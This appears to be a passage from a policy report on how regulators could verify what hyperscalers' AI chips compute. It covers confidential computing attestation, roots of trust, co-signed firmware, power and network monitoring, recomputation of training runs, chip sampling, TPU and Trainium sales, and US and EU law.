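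Apple has promised to publish all the compiled programs, along with tools for studying them. Researchers in its bounty program can also get access to live servers in a research mode. These measures add to what Apple already offered for its own servers. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a security guide, a virtual research environment and rewards for reported flaws. Access to live servers is more than Google offered when it launched Private AI Compute.

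Apple said in June that it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. In July, InfoQ described the updated guide as planned, and Apple does not appear to have published it by early December. Without it, outsiders can't tell which roots of trust Apple pairs or whether every protection is now on.

An accountant's audit doesn't fill the gap. For Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), Ernst & Young examined the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers, but the audit covered a period that ended on April 30, 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

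Krstić also proposed a scale for cloud AI. At Level 0, users depend on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs, and Level 2 adds anonymous requests and software that outsiders can verify. Level 3 adds defenses against altered hardware and against side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. Apple's description of its own service fits Level 3, which is unsurprising because Apple devised the scale. Private AI Compute at its launch would fall between Levels 1 and 2, because it had anonymous requests but outsiders couldn't verify what the servers ran.

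### Why Apple used GPUs and not TPUs

Apple has not said why it uses Nvidia's chips in Google's data centers, even though Google makes its own chips. The most likely reason is that Google had no suitable TPU product to offer. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out TPUs in confidential virtual machines, and Google did not announce TPU 8tx until November.

Press reports from before the announcement are consistent with this. An update from May 2026 to *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* (2025) quotes the journalist Ryan Whitwam, who wrote that Apple had reportedly made a deal to use Nvidia's confidential computing and that the new Siri would not run on TPUs. Apple had also reportedly struggled to run the largest Gemini models on its own servers. MacRumors' *Apple's Overhauled Siri Will Reportedly Run on Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (2026) identified the chip as the B200,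 and Nvidia has since confirmed that Apple uses its Blackwell generation. None of these reports mentions a security comparison between GPUs and TPUs.

Apple would also have lost an independent supplier by choosing TPUs, because Google would have both designed and operated the accelerator. Whatever Apple's reason, the most developed example of divided trust in Google's data centers does not use Google's own accelerators.

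A regulator could copy parts of the design. An append-only ledger of accelerators, kept by someone other than their operator, would help with the problem of omitted machines. But Apple's ledger covers only the machines that Apple's devices may use, and Apple has no reason to count any others Google may have. The service also runs finished models, so its attestations contain no information about how those models were trained.

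### Confidential Space and Intel's verifier

Confidential Space, another system Google Cloud sells, divides trust by moving the verifier to a different company. It lets several organizations combine sensitive data without revealing it to each other or to Google. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel Trust Authority became generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space in June 2026.

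Suppose two banks want to train a fraud detector on their combined records, which are in Amazon's cloud in encrypted form. Google Cloud designed the system's attestation results so that other companies' clouds, including Amazon's, can accept them. The steps are:

1. The banks agree on a program. Each tells Amazon to release its key only to that program, running in a genuine protected virtual machine.
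2. Google starts a virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX. A small program called the Launcher downloads the banks' program.
3. The processor's TDX system produces a signed report with measurements of the virtual machine's firmware and software.
4. The Launcher sends the report to Intel's service.
5. Intel's service checks the signatures, confirms that Intel hasn't revoked the key, and compares the measurements with reference values.
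6. If everything matches, Intel's service issues a signed token.
7. The banks' program presents the token to Amazon, which checks it against each bank's rule and releases the keys.

Google operates the machine, Intel attests to it and Amazon holds the keys. Google seems unable to access the data without another company's help.

Three NCC Group consultants spent 34 person-days testing this version for Google in May 2025 (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025, *Confidential Space Security Assessment*). Unlike NCC Group's review of Nitro, this one included attacks on a running system. The consultants found seven low-risk problems and five informational ones. For example, most processes in the virtual machine ran with full administrator rights, and a Linux feature that restricts programs was on but had no rules to enforce. These weaknesses would mainly help an attacker who had already broken in.

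The review's summary states that the design "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google", but the review's threat model supports a weaker conclusion. In step 5, Intel's service gets its reference values from a store at Google, and Google signs them. Pey and colleagues warn that an insider who altered this store could make Intel's service accept a machine with modified firmware, which could then leak the data. This attack would not require an accomplice at Intel. They also conclude that a corrupt insider at Intel would need an accomplice at Google.

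Intel's service therefore independently checks the measurements, but not whether the measured firmware is safe. The existing safeguards are an audit trail and Google's signature on the reference values. Pey and colleagues suggest that Google should require several people to approve each change, which would stop a rogue employee but not Google as a company. Google could do more by letting an outside laboratory build the firmware from source and add its own signature to the reference values.

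The review left other questions open:

- TDX itself was out of scope, so the conclusions assume that Intel's isolation works.
- Google provides a debug version of the virtual machine that lets people log in. If a bank's rule doesn't explicitly exclude it, whoever runs the program could use the debug version to reach the data. Pey and colleagues found no existing control against this mistake.
- The listed scope doesn't include Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which Confidential Space has fully supported since June 2026.

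A regulator could use the same structure by requiring a company to send its attestations to a verifier the regulator chose. For Gemini on TPUs, though, the verifier would still need a signed report from a chip that Google didn't design.

### Sovereign clouds

In a sovereign cloud, a government's sensitive data stay under local control. Some of them are hyperscalers' technology in the hands of a local company. In France, S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, runs a version of Google's cloud, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. Contracts differ, but the roles normally move like this:

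| Role | Google's own cloud | Sovereign cloud with Google's technology |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, with access to the building | Google | The local company |
| Holder of the keys to customers' stored data | Google or the customer | The local company or the customer |
| Installer of updates | Google | The local company, which can delay them |
| Author of updates | Google | Google |
| Holder of the firmware signing key for Google's chips | Google | Google |
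| Holder of the identity keys for Google's chips | Google | Google |

Only the operator's role really passes from Google to the local company. This is valuable to a regulator, because the local company can count the machines, record who enters and show an inspector around without asking Google. It would also notice if someone from Google wanted to replace a board. But Google keeps most of the ways to falsify an attestation, since the local company runs code it didn't write on chips it can't examine.

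The local company can in principle inspect each update before installing it, but it receives a huge amount of code and has to install security fixes quickly. It could refuse an update that looked suspicious, but refusing all updates would soon make its cloud unsafe.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, shifts less trust away from Amazon. European residents run it through German companies, but Amazon owns those companies. This arrangement may matter a good deal in a dispute about which country's courts can demand data, but it doesn't change how many firms would have to be dishonest.

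Sovereign clouds serve governments and regulated businesses. Google can train Gemini in its own data centers, where it remains the operator. To apply the sovereign cloud arrangement to frontier training, a regulator would have to require the training to take place in a data center that another company ran. That would be much more intrusive than anything Google has accepted from customers.

### What a second root of trust is worth

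If two roots of trust each have a 5% chance of accepting a machine they should reject, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. This is 20 times lower than the chance of failure with one root.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that defeats both roots at once. In the other 99% of cases, both can still fail independently. The total chance that both fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125, or about 1.25%, which is about five times as high as before. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of roots.

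| Roots that must agree | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

Adding a third root barely helps when a common cause can make all the roots fail. Halving the probability of that common cause to 0.5% while keeping two roots would lower the total to about 0.75%, so a regulator would do better to look for suppliers with less in common than to add another similar supplier.

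These figures assume that both roots report on the same component and that the verifier rejects a machine unless they agree. If the verifier accepts either signature, an attacker needs only one root to fail, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice as high as with a single root. The same is true if each root covers a different part of the machine and an attacker needs a flaw in only one part. TPU 8tx may be such a case, since AMD vouches for the host and Google probably vouches for the accelerator.

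There are several realistic common causes:

- **A shared supplier.** TSMC manufactures accelerators for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and processors for AMD.
- **A shared design.** Google lists OpenTitan as the open-source project behind its Titan chips, and any chipmaker can build in Caliptra. A flaw in either design could affect roots of trust from companies that look independent.
- **A shared weakness.** Researchers in 2025 used similar physical attacks on the memory of both Intel's and AMD's processors.
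- **One government's orders.** Apple, Google, Intel, Nvidia and AMD are all American companies, and a US court or agency could order several of them to cooperate in secret.
- **Shared interests.** The US government agreed to buy about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel a month later. Neither makes collusion likely, but suppliers can become less independent after someone has designed a system around them.

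A common cause of failure matters more to some regulators than to others. A US regulator investigating Google needn't worry much about secret orders from the US government, whereas a European one might consider them the main risk. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a firm that wants to deceive will act deliberately rather than fail at random, so the calculation is useful mainly for comparing designs.

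### Co-signed firmware and regulator-held keys

The systems above divide trust between firms that are already separate in the market. When one company both designs and operates a TPU or Trainium chip, a regulator would have to create that division. None of the following proposals is known to be in use on hyperscalers' own accelerators.

Under the most direct proposal, an accelerator would run only firmware that both its maker and a regulator had signed. Caliptra already supports a second signature, from the chip's owner. For a chip that Google makes for itself, the regulator could hold that key instead:

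1. At the factory, Google burns hashes of its own public key and the regulator's into the chip's fuses.
2. Google writes a firmware update and sends the source code to the regulator or to a laboratory that the regulator trusts.
3. The laboratory reviews the code, compiles it and confirms that the result is identical to Google's file.
4. Google and the regulator both sign the file.
5. The boot ROM checks both signatures before it runs the firmware.

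The regulator would have a veto but could not install anything by itself, which would limit the damage if someone stole its key. A smaller step would be to add an outsider to the quorum that controls Google's signing key and require that person's participation in every signature. This would need no change to the chips, but it would work only if Google could not keep a second copy of the key.

The main secret Google would have to reveal is its source code, which would show how its chips work and where they might be weak. If the regulator signed files without seeing the code, its signature would prove only that Google had registered them. Reviews would also delay security fixes. If attackers are already using a flaw, a ten-day review leaves every chip exposed for those ten days. The regulator could sign an urgent fix at once and review it afterward, but a dishonest firm would then have a reason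 to call its updates urgent.

Co-signing does not cover the hardware, so Google could still build an exception into the boot ROM or certify an identity key that belongs to no chip. The regulator could guard against false identities by also certifying each chip at the factory, which would give it a count of the chips. But neither kind of signature would show what approved firmware was computing. Most chips already in service probably couldn't accept a second key either, because their fuses are permanent.

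### Measuring devices outside the chips

A regulator could avoid trusting the accelerator by attaching its own instruments to the cables around it. Baker and colleagues recommend these instruments partly because the chip's designer doesn't have to help make them.

A power meter is the simplest option. Suppose each chip in a TPU 8t pod, with its share of the host and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, though the true figure would depend on the workload. A pod of 9,600 chips would then draw 14.4 megawatts, which is under 3% of the total on a 500-megawatt campus, and ordinary changes in demand could hide it. A meter on the pod's own supply would show clearly whether the pod had been busy for 24 days.

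A network device could show more about what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, chips repeatedly exchange large amounts of data as they update the model together. When they answer users' questions, the traffic depends more on when requests arrive. The device could record the volume and timing of the traffic, or store hashes of the traffic for a later check.

Monitoring devices differ greatly in how much confidential information they could expose. A meter that reports one total a day reveals little more than how busy the pod was, while one that reports thousands of readings a second might reveal something about the model's structure. A network device could read the model's weights if the traffic isn't encrypted, so it would be an attractive target for thieves.

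One defense is to limit what the device can send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes. A device that could physically send only 1,000 bytes a day would need a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, to leak it. The company could watch the output to confirm that the limit works.

Neither instrument covers a building the regulator doesn't know about. A firm could also disguise a training run by adding useless calculations or traffic, though this would slow the run somewhat. Links inside a pod are so fast and numerous that the regulator might be able to monitor only the links between pods, and would then miss a run that fit inside a single pod.

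### Recomputing samples of a training run

A firm can record a training run so that someone else can repeat parts of it. At regular intervals, the firm saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and gives the regulator the checkpoint's hash, so the firm can't alter the copy unnoticed. The regulator chooses intervals at random. For each one, it starts from the saved checkpoint, repeats the calculation with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

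The earlier example of 10²⁶ operations on one pod in 24 days divides into 1,000 intervals of about 35 minutes. If the firm used forbidden data in 5% of them and falsified the records, a regulator that repeated 60 intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false record. The work would take 6% of the original computing, or about 34 hours on a similar pod.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. Computers round the results of most calculations with decimals, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Over 35 minutes, these differences can grow. The regulator would have to use the same type of chip and software, or accept results that are only close, which gives a dishonest firm some room to cheat. To repeat a run on TPUs, the regulator would need TPUs, preferably ones that Google couldn't tamper with.

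This proposal requires the firm to give up the most secrecy, because whoever repeats the calculation needs the model, the data and the training code. The firm could keep these in a sealed room on its own premises, where the regulator's equipment would repeat the calculation and send out only "match" or "no match". The firm would still have to let the regulator's hardware handle its most valuable files.

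Recomputation can confirm that the declared work took place, but not that the firm did nothing else. A firm could stop its records at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, continue training in secret, and pass every test on the declared part. The regulator could catch the crudest version of this by comparing the last declared checkpoint with the model the firm sells. It would have to account for all of the firm's chip time to catch the rest, which again raises the problem of machines left off the list.

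### Inspecting chips drawn at random

A regulator can look for missing chips by sampling in two directions, as accountants do when they check a warehouse. It first picks serial numbers from the firm's register and asks to see those chips within the hour, which exposes entries for chips that don't exist or have gone elsewhere. Then it picks racks in the building and looks for their chips in the register, which exposes chips that the firm left out and that the first check can't find.

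Some of the chips would go on to a laboratory. The regulator would have to choose them itself, seal them and prevent the firm from handling them in transit. The laboratory could read the accessible fuse settings, test the boot ROM with unsigned firmware, and open a few chips to compare their circuits with the layout. At Baker and colleagues' H100 price of $30,000, the 300 or so chips needed to find an alteration in 1% of the fleet would cost about $9 million, excluding the laboratory's work. Opening a chip destroys it, so most would probably get only the electrical tests.

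Counting reveals little about the firm beyond the size and layout of its fleet. The laboratory work reveals much more, because comparing circuits requires the layout files, which contain secrets of the chip's designer and of the foundry that made it. Google, Broadcom and TSMC would all have to agree. The regulator could reduce the risk by keeping the files on computers with no outside connection, in a laboratory that does no work for other chipmakers.

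If an inspector finds no problems in a random sample of chips, that result covers only the day the sample was taken, because the firm could load different firmware the next day. Random sampling also works only in buildings the inspector may enter.

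## Chip sales outside the makers' clouds and the laws that apply

Alphabet, Google's parent company, began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, who expected a small part of the revenue from existing contracts to come in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. Haranas reports that by October the systems were already "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth.

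Google still keeps far more TPUs than it sells. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 2026 sales would be about 200,000 chips, compared with the nearly 1.3 million that Broadcom shipped in two recent quarters. Sales in 2027 would be about 2.1 million chips.

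### Who owns the TPUs and who runs them

A customer can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, use them in a data center that a third company runs, or buy them. It is often hard to tell which a customer has done. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Ashkenazi named no buyers in July and did not describe the commercial terms. Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November, but that count includes customers who only rent.

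| Customer or venture | What is public | Owner of the chips | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in Google's cloud | It rents TPUs | Google | Google |
| Anthropic, through Fluidstack | Fluidstack, a data center startup, helps deliver the TPUs | Unclear | Probably Fluidstack |
| Anthropic, as a buyer | Google sells it TPU systems directly | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Meta | It runs AI models for its products on TPUs | Unclear | Probably Meta |
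| Joint venture with Blackstone | 500 megawatts planned for 2027 | Probably the venture | Probably the venture |
| Oracle and Crux AI | They have agreed to offer TPU systems to customers | Unclear | Probably Oracle and Crux AI |

Anthropic uses all three arrangements. IEEE ComSoc names it as a direct buyer. The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* reports that Google also made a deal with Fluidstack to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for the project. *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (Jander, 2026) describes an April 2026 agreement between Anthropic, Google and Broadcom for 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027, mostly in the United States. That capacity could mean more than 2 million chips. A regulator would have to ask who will own and run them.

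Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* in October 2026, but Meta could be leasing the chips rather than buying them.

Blackstone, an investment company, owns most of the joint venture and is initially investing $5 billion. The venture's chief executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, had worked at Google since 2003. The venture's first 500 megawatts would power about 35 pods of TPU 8t, each of which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days using 4-bit numbers.

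The Information reports that Google has discussed setting up companies that would borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to customers. A finance company, possibly with no engineers, would then legally own the chips, while a second firm ran them and a third trained models on them. A register of accelerators would have to record the owner, the operator and the model developer.

Few outside companies host these chips so far, which makes a regulator's job easier. Executives at Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, which rent out Nvidia GPUs, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt Google's TPUs soon. Nvidia is their main supplier and has invested in them.

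Even a customer who rents from Google may be using a machine in another company's building. Ashkenazi said in July that Google would use more third-party capacity while it built its own, but she did not say how much of the third-party capacity would be TPUs.

### Amazon's plans for Trainium

Amazon went from discussing outside sales of its AI chips to planning them within six months. *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026) reported the discussions in June 2026. On the next earnings call, Jassy told investors there was a "real chance" of such sales, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). In October he said Amazon intended to start them at the end of 2027.

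TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (November 30, 2026) reports that the first products will be ready-to-use systems. Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS did not build and with different types of network equipment. No customer is known to have a Trainium system of its own yet.

The tests raise a question about Nitro, which provides nearly all the protection Amazon describes for Trainium. Nitro Cards encrypt the traffic between instances, so a customer who uses other network equipment may lose that encryption. Amazon also has to decide whether the Nitro Controller will go into the systems it sells, and whose management service will send it commands. If Amazon leaves it out, the systems will need another root of trust. Amazon has not explained what it will do.

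### Which roles move with the chip

A buyer that runs its TPU system itself takes over the operator's role. The other roles are harder to trace because Google does not appear to have published any security documentation for TPU systems in customers' buildings. The most informative public document is Alphabet's quarterly report to investors, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), which describes a TPU sale as hardware, software, installation, support and an extended warranty.

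Alphabet generally records the hardware revenue when "control of the hardware" passes to the customer. In accounting, control means roughly that the customer can decide how to use the machine and gets the benefit of it. It doesn't mean the customer can choose the machine's firmware. Some contracts contain options that Alphabet treats as rights of return, so some of the chips may go back to Google.

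Google almost certainly keeps the firmware signing key for systems it sells, assuming it signs TPU firmware now. It could add a second key for the buyer, as Caliptra allows, but it has not announced this. Google would be unlikely to let the buyer be the only signer, because the buyer could then switch off protections Google wants to keep.

The Titan chips in Google's servers get their identities at the packaging plant, before they reach any data center. If Google does the same for the systems it sells, it will remain the only company that can certify that one is genuine.

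Google itself verifies the machines in its own data centers. A machine in a customer's building could report to Google over the internet, or the customer could run the verifier using reference values from Google, which list the firmware that Google considers correct. A trading firm might reject the first option because its most sensitive machines would need a permanent connection to an outside company. The second would suit a regulator better because the list would exist outside Google.

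The customer can probably delay or refuse an update, as the local company in a sovereign cloud can, but it cannot write its own updates. It may lose its support or warranty if it falls too far behind on them.

**Disabling the machine.** Google could stop supplying updates and spare parts to a customer. It could also revoke the machine's certificate. Verifiers that check for revocation would then reject the machine, but it would keep computing. Google could stop it remotely only if the firmware had a command for this or needed regular permission to run. There is no public evidence that TPUs have either feature.

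A regulator might want a remote shutdown feature, because it could then order Google to halt a training run in a customer's building. But anyone who stole the right key could use it to shut down data centers, and foreign buyers would worry that the US government might order Google to shut theirs down in a dispute.

### How a sale creates a second witness

A regulator can check the number of TPUs a buyer declares against Google's delivery records, as it could with Nvidia's sales. For the TPUs Google keeps, the only comparable check is against Broadcom's total.

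Warranty claims would also help Google estimate how many TPUs a company has. Suppose a company declares 10,000 TPUs but has 30,000. If 2% of chips fail in a year, the declared chips would produce about 200 claims, and all 30,000 would produce about 600. To hide the other 20,000, the company would have to repair them without Google's help. Neither the claims nor the delivery records would show what the chips had computed.

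Google and a customer would have to work together to forge an attestation for the customer's TPU, unless the customer found a physical attack that worked. The same is true of Nvidia and a company that owns its Nvidia GPUs.

A regulator could also now get TPUs for laboratory tests from a buyer, without Google choosing them. The sales contract may forbid the buyer to open the chips, and the regulator might need legal powers to have them opened anyway. The laboratory could test the boot ROM and measure the chip's real speed. Its results would apply to the chips that train Gemini only if those chips had the same silicon and firmware, so the regulator would still need measurements from Google's data centers.

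All of these witnesses have a stake in what they report. If Anthropic had to stop training at a Fluidstack site, Google might have to pay the debts it has guaranteed. But Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models and could gain from reporting a violation or exaggerating one. A regulator should trust Google's delivery records more than its opinion of what a customer is doing.

Chip sales also do the least to help regulators with the chips a company keeps for its own frontier AI development, where the regulator's problem is worst. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July that his first priority in allocating chips was Google's own frontier AI development.

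### Theft, resale and tampering

A TPU that leaves a Google data center should show up as missing from the company's inventory. After a sale, Google may know only where it delivered the chip.

Export-controlled chips can sell well on the black market, as Nvidia's have. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs. Trainium3 chips would also be worth stealing, given the estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 per chip that TechSpot cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

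A stolen TPU is less useful than a stolen GPU. Google sells TPUs in complete systems with their own optical network and compilers (the programs that translate a customer's code into instructions for the chip), so a smuggler would do better to divert whole racks. Few engineers outside Google have run such a system. But the software is becoming easier to use, which would help thieves as well as customers. Tom's Hardware reports that new versions of two widely used programs for running AI models support TPUs through PyTorch, the most common AI framework, mostly without rewriting code.

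Resale may be a bigger problem than theft. When a lease ends or a borrower goes bankrupt, the chips can go to someone outside the original contract. Records of the first delivery would be out of date within a few years unless the law required each new owner to register.

Tampering also becomes easier. A customer can work on its own machine for months, while an employee who attacks one in Google's data center has to get past guards and cameras and may have only minutes. The extra time and access make the physical attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 more practical. A customer that found a flaw in the boot ROM could probably exploit it on every chip of the same generation, including those in Google's data centers, and Google could not repair the ROM with an update. Google offers TPU 8tx partly for customers' own buildings, but it has described no comparable protection for TPU 8t.

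### What the law can require

No law in force in the United States or the European Union is designed to verify what a hyperscaler's chips are doing. The table lists several laws and proposals that are relevant to parts of the question, with their status in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does it reach a hyperscaler's own chips? | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | In force | Yes, if they are fast enough and leave the country | The exporter's records, with some inspections abroad |
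| US rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Apparently, if they serve Chinese companies | Probably the cloud company's customer records |
| Chip Security Act | Proposal | Yes, for exported chips | Location checks, probably run by the companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal, in draft | Indirectly, through the AI developer | Government evaluators inside the company |
| EU AI Act | In force | Indirectly, through the AI developer | The developer's documents and answers |

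**Export licensing.** The US Commerce Department restricts chips according to their performance, regardless of who designed them. It scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Under the department's October 2023 rules, a data center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for China and a number of other countries. TPU 8t scores 12,600 × 4 = 50,400, and Trainium2 scores 667 × 16 = 10,672, so both score more than twice the threshold.

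Google may need a license to ship TPUs to its own data center in one of those countries, because sending a chip abroad is an export even if Google still owns and operates it. But a sale from Google to a company in Texas is not an export, and most of Anthropic's planned 3.5 gigawatts will be in the United States. Regulators can therefore learn little from export records about the largest known TPU deal, and nothing about a training run in one of Google's American data centers.

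The American government relies heavily on the exporter's account of who will use the chips and where. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and officials can visit some buyers abroad to check that the chips are there.

Chinese companies could avoid export licensing by renting restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Commerce Department now requires a license for advanced AI chips if a data center uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

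The rule should cover TPUs and Trainium if the department measures them as it does for export. It relies on the cloud company to know who its customers are. The company's billing records are fairly good evidence, since it wants to get paid, but a Chinese company could rent the chips through a front company in Singapore. The rule does not cover what Google or Amazon trains for itself.

**The Chip Security Act.** Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require restricted chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, starting six months after it became law. Companies with export licenses would also have to report chips that had been diverted. One way to verify a chip's location is to have it send a signed reply to a server at a known place. The 

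time the reply takes gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

The bill would cover exported TPUs and Trainium chips, and it would help most with resale and theft. For a TPU, the signature would presumably depend on a key that Google certifies, and Google might also run the servers. The government would then get its evidence from Google, although a buyer who moved a chip could not easily fake the reply. The bill does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

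Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill on December 3, 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. As the title suggests, the controls' chances depended partly on President Trump's approval.

The proposed SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator its own view of a hyperscaler's AI work. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

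An evaluator inside Google could ask for the scheduling logs of a training run, compare them with the power bill and talk to the engineers. Most of this evidence would still come from Google's systems, but Google would no longer decide which parts of it the government saw. How much evaluators could check would depend on whether the final text let them into data centers as well as offices, and whether they could demand firmware and signing records. Most of the measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. By then, Google would have sold several gigawatts of TPU systems, by Morgan Stanley's estimate.

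**The EU AI Act.** The European Union regulates any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever chips it uses. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. A TPU 8t pod training with 4-bit numbers at 40% utilization would pass it in under two and a half days.

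The developer calculates the total itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow an estimate based either on the hardware and its running time or on the model's design, with an error of up to 30%. This is sensible because utilization is uncertain, but it leaves a developer some choice near the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The Commission could ask Google for attestations and scheduling logs if it could show it needed them. Neither article mentions entering a data center or taking chips to a laboratory.

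A developer that supplies false or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet took in $229.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so if revenue continued at that pace, the maximum would be about $14 billion. This gives Google a strong reason to answer truthfully, provided the Commission can detect a false answer. But Article 91 applies to the model's developer, so the Commission could not use it to ask a company such as Fluidstack how many TPUs it runs for Anthropic.
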